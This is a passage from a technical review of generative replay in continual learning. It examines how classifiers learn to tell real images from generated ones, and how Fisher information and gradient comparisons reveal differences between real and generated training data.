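The classifier makes no mistakes in training but gets every real old image wrong. More generally, let $v_s$ be the content direction and $v_d$ the origin direction, at right angles to each other. The score of a real old image is then proportional to

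$$(v_s+v_d)\cdot(v_d-v_s)=\lVert v_d\rVert^2-\lVert v_s\rVert^2$$

so the classifier fails as soon as the origin difference is larger than the content difference. If the origin number were only ±0.5, the real old image would score −1 + 0.25 = −0.75, which is correct. This may be why replay works for digits even when a VAE's blur is easy to see.

Including real old images in the training data would remove the problem. Each would have the features (−1, +2) and move the weights in the direction (1, −2). The −2 would cancel the new images' contribution to the origin weight.

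In practice, features also vary within a class, and this variation affects how much weight each one should get. If the variation is normally distributed and the same for both classes, the best linear classifier weights each feature by the difference between the classes divided by the feature's variance. Suppose content averages ±1 with a standard deviation of 1, and origin averages only ±0.5 but with a standard deviation of 0.2. The weights are then proportional to 1 and 12.5, and a typical real old image scores −1 + 6.25 = +5.25. A trace too faint for a person to notice can therefore outweigh the content if nearly every generated image has it.

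### The diagnosis from inverted images

James Smith and colleagues gave an early, clear account of the shortcut in *Always Be Dreaming*. They were trying to explain a failure of DeepInversion, which produces replay images by inverting the old classifier. On tasks with similar images, its developers had found it no better than Learning without Forgetting, which replays nothing and only trains the new network to reproduce the old network's outputs on new images.

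Smith and colleagues trained a network on two tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each, with inverted images in place of the first task's data. They then compared sets of images by their features in the network's last layer before the output. Their measure, the mean image distance, is

$$\mathrm{MID}(a,b)=\left\lVert\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sigma_a}\right\rVert$$

where $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the average features of the two sets and $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of each feature in set *a*. Dividing by $\sigma_a$ keeps features that naturally vary a lot from dominating the result.

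Real images of the first task were further from inverted images of the same classes than from real images of the second task. Maximum mean discrepancy gave the same ordering. In the linear example, if both numbers had a standard deviation of 1, real old images would be 4 away from generated old images and only 2 away from real new images. A boundary between generated old images and real new ones then leaves real old images on the same side as the new ones.

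Their remedy was to stop the features from learning the difference in the first place. It splits training into three parts:

- **Learning the new classes.** The classification loss uses only real new images and only the outputs for new classes. Because all of these images are real, knowing an image's origin doesn't reduce this loss. Smith and colleagues call it a local classification loss.
- **Preserving old features.** A second loss penalises changes to the features on both real and inverted images. It uses the old output layer's weights to protect most strongly the features that affect old classes.
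- **Separating old from new.** The final layer trains on all images and classes, but this loss can't change the features beneath it.

With ten tasks on CIFAR-100, this raised final accuracy from 10.9% for DeepInversion to 33.7%. The two methods produced images the same way and differed only in their losses, so the inverted images contained much more useful information than DeepInversion had used. Joint training reached 69.9%. Ordinary replay from a buffer of 2,000 real images reached 24.0%, though a stronger method with the same buffer reached 45.9%.

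Replacing the local loss alone with the standard one cut accuracy from 33.7% to 16.5%. This is more direct evidence for the shortcut than the feature distances. But removing other parts also lowered accuracy, to 15.9% without feature preservation on real images and to 9.8% without the step that separates old from new. That step still trains the final layer on inverted old images and real new ones, so the layer can use any trace in the features of whether an image is inverted or real.

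The method was less successful on larger photographs. In a single run on 50 ImageNet classes, it scored 71.5%, while a stronger variant of Learning without Forgetting scored 72.7% without any replay. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) also report in *Dual-consistency Model Inversion for Non-exemplar Class Incremental Learning* that the shift between inverted and real images makes old classes harder to recognize.

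### Diffusion images and linear probes

Inverted images often look unnatural, so one might expect a modern image generator to avoid the problem. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DiffClass*, tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained a classifier on four tasks of five ImageNet classes each, replacing the old classes' images with generated ones, and compared it with a classifier trained only on real images. After the fourth task, the accuracies on real test images were:

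| Classes | Generated old images | Real old images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First task | 47.7% | 86.0% |
| Second task | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| Third task | 51.1% | 83.5% |
| Fourth task (newest) | 89.3% | 81.3% |

With generated images, the classifier lost more than 30 points on each old task but gained 8 on the newest one. It assigned most of the misclassified old images to the newest classes, as expected from the linear example. It still classified about half the old images correctly, so whether an image was real or generated didn't always outweigh what it showed. The classifier did only slightly worse on the first task than on the third, perhaps because the generator was frozen and so was never trained on its own images.

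Zverev and colleagues measured how easily real images can be told apart from generated ones using a classifier's features. They ran Deep Diffusion-based Generative Replay on CIFAR-100, split into five tasks. After each task, they trained a linear probe, a linear classifier that takes another network's features as input, to separate the real images from the generated ones. Every probe was at least 99.9% accurate.

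The features therefore encode whether an image is generated or real, but this doesn't prove that the classifier uses that information. The probe was just as accurate after the first task, when there were no old classes to replay and so no shortcut to learn. In the same paper, a classifier trained only on real images of flowers mapped generated ones closer to the centre of its feature space, and a classifier trained only on generated images did the same with real ones. Neither had trained on both kinds of image, so a network can separate them without any incentive to do so.

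The pattern of errors is also inconclusive. The digit experiments of van de Ven and colleagues showed that plain sequential training, too, produces a network that distinguishes classes within a task but assigns old images to new classes. Meng and colleagues' comparison with real images rules out sequential training as the whole explanation, but it does not rule out other flaws in the generated images. A better test is to reduce the information about origin without changing the images and see whether accuracy on old classes recovers.

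### Removing origin from the features

*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* ran this test in 2026 with a method called DREAM. For each old class of CIFAR-100, the frozen generator Qwen-Image produces 500 images from stored descriptions, matching the number of real training images in that class. The old classifier then labels each image, choosing only among the classes in that image's task, and DREAM discards the mislabeled ones, which leaves about 468 images per class.

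DREAM also generates images of the new classes. Comparing these with real images of the same classes gives an estimate of how origin affects the features, with relatively little interference from content. It then applies three corrections:

1. **Centring** subtracts an average from each image's features. For a real image this is the average over real new-class images, and for a generated image it is the average over generated ones.
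2. **Projection** shrinks the directions in which real and generated images differ most. For each new class, DREAM subtracts the average generated features from the features of every real image and finds the main direction of the results. It then combines these directions across classes and keeps the five strongest.
3. **A prototype loss** pulls the corrected features of real and generated images towards an average of real features for their class.

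For features *z*, the first two steps give

$$\tilde z=(I-\gamma\,UU^{\top})(z-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the image's origin, the columns of *U* are the five directions, and $\gamma$ sets how much to shrink them. DREAM uses $\gamma=0.8$, which leaves a fifth of the features' size in those directions. At test time every image is real, so the classifier always subtracts the real average.

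The results below are average incremental accuracies on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. All versions also train the new network to match the old network's features.

| Corrections | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None (raw replay) | 33.27% |
| Centring | 41.02% |
| Projection | 58.46% |
| Centring and projection | 67.69% |
| Centring, projection and prototype loss | 69.73% |

Training on new data alone scored 24.72%, so the generated images added less than 9 points in raw replay. Centring and projection together added another 34 points. This is strong evidence that raw replay failed mainly because of how the classifier used the images, rather than because the images lacked information about the old classes.

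Within-task accuracy, measured when the classifier is given the task and chooses only among that task's ten classes, supports this. The paper reports 86.75% for DREAM, 4.66 points above raw replay, which puts raw replay at about 82.1%. (One passage assigns the 86.75% to raw replay instead.) Raw replay thus preserved most of the distinctions within each task, even though it scored only 33.27% across tasks.

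DREAM also outperformed raw replay on other photographs. The table gives average incremental accuracy over ten tasks. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of small images.

| Training | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 classes | Tiny-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New data only | 24.72% | 26.29% | 20.06% |
| Raw replay | 33.27% | 47.41% | 24.68% |
| DREAM | 69.73% | 76.57% | 52.92% |
| Joint training | 70.45% | 77.13% | 58.55% |

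On CIFAR-100, DREAM scored almost 10 points lower when it replayed generated images of old classes than when it had real images for all of them. With the real images it scored 79.37%, above joint training's 70.45%, perhaps because the generated images of new classes and the extra losses helped too. With generated images, DREAM came within a point of joint training, but that comparison understates the accuracy lost by not replaying real images.

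Smaller shares of real images also helped. With 10% real old-class data, accuracy rose to 73.21%, and with 50% it rose to 77.78%. The paper attributes the rise to a weaker link between an image's origin and its label. But real images are also better training data in general, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. *Class-Incremental Learning using Diffusion Model for Distillation and Replay* (2023) added Stable Diffusion images to existing class-incremental methods and reported significant gains, especially when memory for real images was very limited. It left narrowing the gap between generated and real images to future work.

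### How origin differs from a constant shift

If origin changed the features of every class in exactly the same way, centring would be enough to remove the difference. In the linear example, real new images average (+1, +2) and generated new images average (+1, −2). Subtracting each average from the images of the same origin moves both a generated old image at (−1, −2) and a real old image at (−1, +2) to (−2, 0).

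Centring alone added less than 8 points, so the difference between real and generated images must vary between classes or images. Shrinking five directions gave an accuracy of 69.73%, compared with 66.74% for shrinking one. These results contradict the paper's derivation, which treats the difference as one constant vector.

The difference between real and generated images seems to be partly shared between old and new classes. The correction used directions estimated only from new classes, but it halved the average distance between real and generated features of old classes, from 1.14 to 0.56. The remaining distance may account for some of the 10 points that DREAM loses by replaying generated images.

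### Why a better generator hardly helped

Replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Qwen-Image, a newer and more capable generator, raised the score of raw replay only from 32.65% to 33.27%. With DREAM's corrections, the same change raised it from 68.84% to 69.73%.

The linear example suggests that more realistic images reduce the loss of accuracy only if they also make it harder to tell generated images from real ones. A generator can draw a horse's anatomy correctly and still give all its images a similar texture or lighting. The shortcut depends more on how consistent such a trace is than on how noticeable it is. Newer generators also aren't necessarily closer to real data in the ways that matter for training. ImageNet classifiers trained on Qwen's images, for example, performed poorly.

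Mixing generators helped raw replay more than upgrading the generator did. When Stable Diffusion produced half the classes and Qwen-Image the other half, raw replay averaged 39.21%, compared with 32.96% for a single generator. This is probably because two sets of artefacts give the classifier a less uniform cue. Two sets also seem harder to correct with one set of directions, since DREAM scored slightly lower with mixed generators (68.06%) than with single ones (69.29%).

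### Why removing the directions completely hurt

Setting $\gamma$ to 1 removes the estimated directions entirely, but this lowers accuracy. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.8 to 1 reduced accuracy from 69.73% to 56.92% on CIFAR-100, and from 88.98% to 65.78% on CIFAR-10 in five tasks.

The paper's explanation is that these directions also contain content, which is likely given how DREAM estimates them. Subtracting the average generated horse from a real horse leaves that horse's pose, colour and background as well as the effect of origin. The more directions DREAM keeps, the more content they probably include. Shrinking ten directions instead of five lowered accuracy to 62.02%, even with $\gamma$ at 0.8.

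Partial shrinking can be enough to break the shortcut. In the linear example, a $\gamma$ of 0.8 reduces the origin number from ±2 to ±0.4. Gradient descent then learns weights proportional to 1 and 0.4, and a real old image scores −1 + 0.16 = −0.84, so it is classified correctly.

But a shrunken feature still carries the same information. A classifier could multiply the shrunken origin number by five and recover the shortcut completely. When the example includes variation within each class, shrinking reduces both the difference and the variation, so the best linear classifier for the training data would still make the same mistakes. DREAM's correction therefore depends on gradient descent's tendency to rely on large features before small ones. Longer training or a different optimiser might weaken its effect.

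It is also unclear which directions the method removes in some experiments. In the main description, the method finds one direction per new class and then combines them, so a task with two classes yields at most two directions. The CIFAR-10 experiment has two classes per task, yet accuracy peaked at five directions. An appendix describes a different calculation that analyses all the differences at once and can yield more than two.

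### Generated images of the new classes

Adding generated images of the new classes weakens the link between origin and label, even if the features are not corrected. In the linear example, such an image has the features (+1, −2). The boundary that separates old from new by the widest margin then depends only on content, and a real old image scores −1, which correctly classifies it as old.

Even with generated new-class images added, every real image in the training data still belongs to a new class. A flexible classifier can therefore learn to label an image as old only when it both looks like an old class and is generated. This rule makes no mistakes in training but would misclassify real images of old classes. The DREAM paper says its raw-replay baseline uses "the same data" as the full method. If that data includes the generated new-class images, adding them was far from enough.

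Training only on generated images, for both old and new classes, would remove the cue completely. But the classifier would have no real images to learn from, and classifiers trained only on generated photographs usually do much worse on real ones.

Generated new-class images are more useful when combined with domain adaptation, a family of methods that make features similar across two sources of data. Standard versions match the overall distributions of the two sources. In generative replay without generated new-class images, the generated data contain only old classes and the real data only new ones, so making the distributions identical would also erase the difference between old and new classes. The DREAM paper tested two standard methods on CIFAR-100. CORAL scored 46.34% and a method based on maximum mean discrepancy scored 52.81%, both well above raw replay but far below DREAM.

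Meng and colleagues combined three measures in DiffClass:

- They fine-tuned small add-on modules in Stable Diffusion for each task, to bring the generated images closer to the real ones and keep their quality consistent between tasks.
- They generated twice as many images of the new classes as there were real ones, then kept at most as many as there were real ones, choosing those near the average of their class.
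- They gave the classifier a second output that predicts whether an image is real or generated. During training, a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of this output's gradient before it reaches the features. The output learns to detect origin while the features change to make detection harder.

In five tasks on 100 ImageNet classes, the full method had a final accuracy of 67.26%. This fell to 51.17% without the fine-tuning, 55.22% without the origin prediction and 52.94% without the new-class images. Each removal lowered accuracy by at least 12 points, so the measures depend on one another. Origin prediction without new-class images did slightly worse than new-class images without origin prediction, as one would expect if hiding origin also hid the difference between old and new classes.

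### Comparing the remedies

The table shows how much accuracy fell when researchers removed one remedy and left the rest of the method unchanged. The datasets and measures differ from row to row, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

| Remedy | Test | Without it | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local classification loss | CIFAR-100, ten tasks, final accuracy | 16.5% | 33.7% |
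| Origin prediction with gradient reversal | 100 ImageNet classes, five tasks, final accuracy | 55.2% | 67.3% |
| Generated new-class images | 100 ImageNet classes, five tasks, final accuracy | 52.9% | 67.3% |
| Centring and projection | CIFAR-100, ten tasks, average incremental accuracy, no prototype loss | 33.3% | 67.7% |

A local loss is the simplest of these remedies and needs no generated images of new classes. But it never trains the features on old and new classes together in one classification loss, and this joint training is the main benefit of replay for distinguishing classes from different tasks. Only the final layer learns these distinctions. The other remedies train the whole network on old and new classes at once, but they need a good estimate of how an image's origin, real or generated, affects the features.

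DREAM and DiffClass perform similarly. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, DREAM's average incremental accuracy was 69.73% and DiffClass's was 68.05%. When both used Stable Diffusion 1.5, DREAM's was 68.84%. DREAM doesn't fine-tune the generator, which its developers estimate cuts preparation time per task from about 100 minutes to 50 when both methods use the same generator. They made this estimate without access to DiffClass's code.

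Other methods change the loss or the images. *CCSI* (Ayromlou, Tsang and colleagues, 2024) adds a contrastive loss to help a network trained on inverted medical images generalise to real ones. Such losses generally bring the features of similar examples together and push others apart. *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (Honda, 2026) makes replay images by slightly altering real images of the new task. These images should therefore have much the same texture as the new data, which may weaken the shortcut, but the alterations could leave a trace of their own.

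### What a frozen generator assumes

A frozen text-to-image model doesn't store the old training images, so methods such as DREAM satisfy the usual rule against keeping them. But the web images that trained the generator probably include many pictures of horses, chairs and other benchmark classes. This gives the learner outside information about the old classes that it wouldn't have if it trained its own generator.

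The generator's earlier training makes some comparisons uneven. On CIFAR-100, DREAM beat SEED, a method without replay, by almost 8 points. SEED learned only from the benchmark's images, so some of DREAM's lead may come from that earlier training. The comparison with joint training is uneven for the same reason, because joint training also used no generated images.

A pretrained generator is useful only if it can generate images of the old classes from a description. That is a reasonable assumption for common animals and objects, but less so for a newly discovered disease or a rare fault in a machine part. Ayromlou and colleagues chose inversion for medical images partly because it doesn't require a model pretrained on medical data.

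DREAM's stored descriptions take up little memory, but descriptions of photographs showing patients or private homes could reveal some of the private information the learner was supposed to forget.

Finally, DREAM assumes that the generator's artefacts stay similar from task to task, so that directions estimated from new classes also apply to old ones. A generator that keeps learning may break this assumption, because it has copied its oldest classes most often. A correction estimated from the newest classes might then leave much of the shortcut in place for the oldest.

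## What gradients and Fisher information reveal about the gap

A drop in accuracy shows that generated images are worse training data than real ones, but not how their effects on the network differ. To find out, some researchers compare the gradients from real and generated images. Others compare squared gradients, usually as Fisher information, which estimates how strongly a network's output depends on each parameter. The most direct comparison found clear differences between the two kinds of image. The researchers concluded that they push the parameters in different directions, but squared gradients don't show direction.

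### Fisher information and two shortcuts

For an input *x*, a classifier with parameters $\theta$ gives each class *y* a probability $p_\theta(y\,|\,x)$. Its Fisher information matrix is

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(y|x)}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y\,|\,x)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\,|\,x)^{\top}\big]$$

The outer average is over inputs, and the inner average is over labels drawn from the network's own probabilities rather than the true labels. A small parameter change $\delta$ alters the network's probabilities by about $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}F\delta$, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the network fits its data well, $F$ also approximates the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

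The matrix has a row and a column for every parameter. For ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, that is more than 100 trillion entries. Researchers therefore usually keep only the diagonal, with one value per parameter:

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y p_\theta(y\,|\,x)\left(\frac{\partial\log p_\theta(y\,|\,x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

The diagonal of the Fisher matrix leaves out how parameters act together. Suppose every gradient in a two-parameter network is a multiple of (1, 1). Raising one parameter and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect to first order, but the estimated harm based on the diagonal alone is the same as for raising both.

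The other shortcut, the empirical Fisher information, uses the labels in the dataset instead of labels drawn from the network:

$$\tilde F_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial\log p_\theta(y_n\,|\,x_n)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

The empirical Fisher needs one gradient per example instead of one per class for each example, but its value can be very different from the Fisher's. Suppose a network classifies 100 images as 3s with a probability of 0.99, and one of its parameters directly shifts the log-odds between a 3 and a 5. An image's squared gradient for that parameter is 0.01² = 0.0001 if its label is 3, and 0.99² = 0.9801 if its label is 5. The Fisher weights these by the network's probabilities, which gives 0.0099. If all 100 labels are 3, the empirical Fisher is only 0.0001. If one label is 5, it is also 0.0099, but 99% of that comes from one image.

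The two versions therefore agree when the network's probabilities match how often each label really occurs. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig argue in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) that this is unlikely in practice, because it requires a correct model and enough data relative to the model's capacity. Large networks fit their training labels almost perfectly, so the empirical values approach zero even though the loss is still curved. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) also found the empirical version considerably less useful as a measure of curvature.

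Kunstner and colleagues point out what the empirical version does measure. If $g_i$ is the gradient of one example's loss with respect to parameter *i*, and $\bar g_i$ is its average over the data, then

$$\tilde F_i=\mathrm{Var}(g_i)+\bar g_i^{\,2}$$

At the end of training the average gradient is close to zero, so the empirical Fisher consists almost entirely of the variation between examples.

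Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, measured how much the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix misses. They trained a diffusion model on MNIST small enough for the full empirical matrix to fit in memory. One direction dominated the matrix, with an eigenvalue typically 10 to 100 times larger than the next. The diagonal's error, relative to the size of the full matrix, was close to 1.0 at every noise level, the error a matrix of zeros would give.

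### The weight-consolidation penalty

Fisher information entered continual learning through elastic weight consolidation, the best-known form of weight consolidation. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, add a penalty to the loss on the new task:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

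Here $\theta_i^*$ is the parameter's value after the old tasks and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls each parameter back to its old value like a spring, which is stiffer where $F_i$ is larger. With $\lambda = 100$, moving a parameter by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.25 if its Fisher value is 0.5, but only 0.0025 if the value is 0.005.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested whether Fisher values identify important parameters by adding noise to the parameters of a network that played the video game Breakout. Noise that was smaller for parameters with high Fisher values did less damage than uniform noise. But noise restricted to changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher estimate, did just as much damage as the scaled noise, so the estimate had missed some parameters that mattered.

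How researchers compute the Fisher values also matters. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five methods on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, with the network told which task each image came from.

| How the penalty's Fisher values are computed | Final accuracy | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All classes, every training image | 84.91% | 972 s |
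| All classes, 500 images | 84.57% | 668 s |
| One class per image, drawn from the network's probabilities | 83.77% | 817 s |
| True class only (empirical Fisher) | 83.28% | 817 s |
| True class only, gradients combined over 128 images before squaring | 83.38% | 667 s |
| No penalty | 69.53% | 627 s |

Van de Ven recommends computing the inner average exactly and using fewer images to save time. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the exact method's 1.6-point lead over the empirical one is suggestive but not conclusive. On MNIST, all five methods reached about 99%, but their best values of λ differed by orders of magnitude.

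Combining gradients before squaring is probably the most common method, since two popular continual-learning libraries use it. However, positive and negative gradients then cancel. If a library averages 128 independent gradients whose true mean is zero, the squared result is 128 times smaller than the average of the individual squares. A larger penalty weight λ can compensate for this, but two studies that combine different numbers of gradients aren't measuring the same quantity.

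A penalty seems to work even with rough Fisher estimates. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) replaced the Fisher values with the running average of squared gradients that some optimisers already keep, and accuracy rose slightly. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) tries to correct the low weight of well-fitted examples by reversing the sign of the network's raw class scores before computing the gradients. A confident correct answer then counts as a confident mistake and produces a large gradient.

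Wiest (2026) found in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* that penalising the first-order change in each old example's loss leads exactly to the empirical Fisher. The empirical Fisher weights each example by the squared gradient of its loss with respect to the network's output, so corrupted examples with a high loss can dominate the estimate. Wiest divides by this weight so that every example counts about equally. Without this correction, a few distorted or mislabelled replay images could account for most of the empirical Fisher measured on generated data.

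### Measuring overlap with a cosine

To compare the Fisher values from two datasets, researchers often use the cosine. For lists of values *a* and *b*, it is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Suppose a network with three parameters has the Fisher values (4, 1, 0) on real images and (1, 1, 4) on generated ones. The products of the matching values sum to 4 + 1 + 0 = 5, and the two vectors have lengths √17 and √18, so their cosine is 5/17.5 ≈ 0.29. The network's predictions depend mostly on the first parameter for real images and mostly on the third for generated ones.

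Kirkpatrick and colleagues defined overlap differently. They scale each matrix so that its diagonal sums to one, then subtract a squared distance between the matrices from one. For diagonal matrices, this gives

$$\text{overlap}(a,b)=\sum_i\sqrt{\frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}\cdot\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}}$$

The same two lists score 0.55 on this measure. Both measures run from 0 to 1 for Fisher values, but you can't compare a score on one with a score on the other.

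### Overlap between real and generated ImageNet images

In the Triple Memory Networks paper, Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of forgetting in generative replay. They trained a ResNet-18 on real images of ten ImageNet classes and then on generated images of the same classes, to imitate learning a task and later replaying it. They measured the diagonal empirical Fisher on real and on generated images, and used the cosine to compare the two for ten groups of weights in each of the network's last two blocks.

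They repeated the experiment with a consolidation penalty of increasing strength during training on generated images. Their penalty omits the factor of ½ in the formula of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, so a λ of 10 here equals a λ of 20 there. The table summarises the ten cosines in each block.

| Penalty strength | Block 3: range | Block 3: mean | Block 4: range | Block 4: mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
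| λ = 0 | 0.60–0.84 | 0.76 | 0.22–0.65 | 0.51 |
| λ = 10 | 0.81–0.98 | 0.87 | 0.76–0.92 | 0.84 |
| λ = 100 | 0.90–0.97 | 0.93 | 0.68–0.94 | 0.87 |
| λ = 1000 | 0.81–1.00 | 0.95 | 0.83–0.99 | 0.91 |

Without the penalty, overlap was lower in block 4, which is nearer the output. Even a weak penalty raised it sharply there. The lowest value in the table, 0.22 for one group of convolution weights in block 4, rose to 0.82 at λ = 10. The averages rose at every step from one λ to the next, but the overlap of individual groups fell in 9 of 60 cases. One group in block 4 went from 0.76 to 0.68 and then to 0.85.

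Wang and colleagues concluded that without the penalty, real and generated images move the parameters in different directions, and that consolidation brings those directions closer. The penalty improved accuracy in their full method, but the cosines don't establish that this is why.

### Why low overlap doesn't mean different directions

Squaring each entry of a gradient removes its sign. If real images give the gradient (2, −1) and generated ones give (−2, 1), training on one undoes training on the other. But both squared gradients are (4, 1), so their cosine similarity is 1.

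Squared gradients don't determine whether two gradients point in similar or opposing directions. In the three-parameter example, the values (4, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 4) could come from the gradients (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 2), whose cosine is 0.55, or from (2, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 2), whose cosine is −0.55. Keeping the whole Fisher matrix wouldn't help, because a gradient and its opposite give the same matrix.

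The scale of the cosine is misleading too. Gradients can be positive or negative, so unrelated ones tend to have a cosine near 0. Fisher values are never negative, so their cosine can't be either. For long lists of unrelated values, it is about

$$\frac{\bar a\,\bar b}{\sqrt{\overline{a^2}}\,\sqrt{\overline{b^2}}}$$

where a bar marks an average over parameters. If the values are squares of independent standard normal numbers, their mean is 1 and their mean square is 3, so unrelated lists score 1/3. If each value is instead an average of ten such squares, unrelated lists score 0.83. If a few parameters have far larger values than the rest, unrelated lists usually score close to 0. A cosine of 0.5 could therefore be far above chance in one layer and below it in another.

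The experiment also lacks a comparison between two sets of real images. Two random halves of the real dataset would score below 1 too, because they contain different examples. The observed average of 0.51 in block 4 would indicate a large difference if the two halves scored 0.95 there, but would mean little if they scored 0.55. The table reports only averages, not the variation between runs.

*Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) shows how useful such a baseline is. It compared a language model's gradients on synthetic question–answer pairs and synthetic documents, both produced from two source collections. Gradients for question–answer pairs from different collections had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94, while those for question–answer pairs and documents had a similarity of at most 0.26, even when both came from the same collection. A change of subject alone hardly lowered the similarity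 for question–answer pairs, so the low score reflects the kind of text.

The rise in overlap with λ can be explained more simply by the penalty's effect on the weights. Fisher values depend on the weights as well as the images, and a strong penalty keeps the weights close to where they were after training on real images. Wang and colleagues' description doesn't make clear when they measured the values. If they measured each dataset's values after training on that dataset, a larger λ made the two sets of weights more alike. If they measured both at the end, a larger λ kept the network closer to one that fits the real images. In either case, λ changed the network rather than the images, so the rise doesn't show that the mismatch between the images became smaller or less harmful.

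Overlap in the final layers is also hard to interpret without a baseline. It is lower near the output, even though the real and generated images have the same ten labels. This could be because the network uses the two sets of images differently. It could also be because fewer parameters dominate the Fisher values in block 4, which would lower the score even for unrelated data.

### Discriminator and classifier in a GAN

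Wang and colleagues made a second comparison, within an AC-GAN. In this type of GAN, one network acts as both the discriminator, which separates real from generated images, and the auxiliary classifier, which predicts their class. They trained the AC-GAN on ten classes arriving in sequence, then compared the empirical Fisher values of the discriminator and the classifier in the layers the two share. This time they also reported the correlation, which is the cosine computed after subtracting the average from each set of values.

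| Shared weights | MNIST: cosine | MNIST: correlation | SVHN: cosine | SVHN: correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First convolution | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| Second convolution | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Third convolution | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Second normalisation layer | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.44 | −0.09 |
| Third normalisation layer | 0.56 | −0.03 | 0.48 | −0.07 |

Unrelated Fisher values can have a high cosine. In the first convolution on SVHN, the cosine is 0.70 although the correlation is practically zero. The two functions' Fisher values have almost no linear relation in any of the three convolutions, so the fall in cosine from 0.70 to 0.08 mainly reflects a fall in the cosine that unrelated values would have. It doesn't show that the functions become less similar from layer to layer.

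Low overlap means that the two functions depend on different weights, which should leave less room for interference. If they depended on entirely separate weights, training one wouldn't harm the other. Wang and colleagues suspected the opposite, that the functions interfere because their overlap is poor. Functions that depend on the same weights can conflict or help each other, and telling which requires the signs of the gradients. A separate classifier may still be a good design, but low overlap isn't a reason for it.

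Kirkpatrick and colleagues interpreted overlap in this way. They trained a network with six hidden layers on versions of MNIST with shuffled pixels. As a control, they compared tasks that differed only in an 8 × 8 square at the centre of the image, and overlap was high in every layer. When the tasks differed in a 26 × 26 square, which covers most of the image, overlap was low in the early layers but high near the output. They concluded that the network used separate weights for the different inputs and shared weights for the common labels. This conclusion is about which weights each task uses, a question that squared gradients can address.

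### Gradients with their signs

The direct way to find out whether training on one dataset harms another is to multiply their gradients without squaring them. Du (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay*, sets out the reasoning. If a training step changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta d$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, the loss on old data becomes approximately

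$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta-\eta d)\approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\cdot d$$

A positive product means that the step reduces the old loss, and a negative one means that it causes forgetting. With replay, *d* is a mix of the gradients on new and replayed data. Let *A* be the size of the negative product between the real old gradient and the new one, and *B* the positive product between the real old gradient and the replayed one. With *r* as the new task's share of the training data, the step doesn't raise the old loss if

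$$1-r\;\ge\;\frac{A}{A+B}$$

Du's result assumes that the replayed examples approximate the real past, and the experiments use a buffer of about 1,000 real examples. On pairs of rotated digits, this buffer cut average forgetting from 35.2 to 11.7 percentage points. Du explains the improvement in terms of conflicting gradients but reports no measurements of them.

An imperfect generator can make *B* much smaller. In the earlier one-measurement example, where the generator halves the old class's standard deviation, the solver has two parameters, a slope and a constant. At the joint optimum, the average gradients are:

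| Data | Slope | Constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real old class | 0.148 | 0.099 |
| Generated old class | 0.019 | 0.029 |
| New class | −0.148 | −0.099 |

The real and generated gradients point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.92, but the generated one is only a fifth as long, so at equal weight it can't balance the gradient from the new class. For a step to leave the loss on real old data unchanged, replay needs half the weight when it uses real old data, where *A* and *B* are equal, and 85% when it uses generated data.

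Fisher overlap also fails to detect this mismatch. The empirical Fisher values are (0.188, 0.049) on the real old class and (0.0048, 0.0036) on the generated one. Their cosine similarity is 0.93, even though the real values sum to 28 times as much as the generated ones. Cosine similarity ignores this difference in size, which is the main sign of the mismatch here. The difference between the two average gradients, the bias described earlier, keeps both direction and size.

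Gradient products have two limits. When a new task begins, the gradient of the old loss is close to zero, as in the stability gap, so the product is close to zero for any replay data. The change in the old loss then depends on its curvature, which the Fisher information can approximate. The product also describes only one small step from one set of weights. A generator could give nearly the right gradient at the start of the new task and a very wrong one later, so a single measurement isn't enough.

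### Gradients when a generator trains on its own samples

The same product can show what happens to the generator. *Neon* (Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk, 2025) studies a generator that trains briefly on its own samples. It compares the generator's average gradient on those samples, $r_s$, with the gradient it would have on unlimited real data, $r_d$. If the product of the two is negative, this training moves the parameters away from the real distribution.

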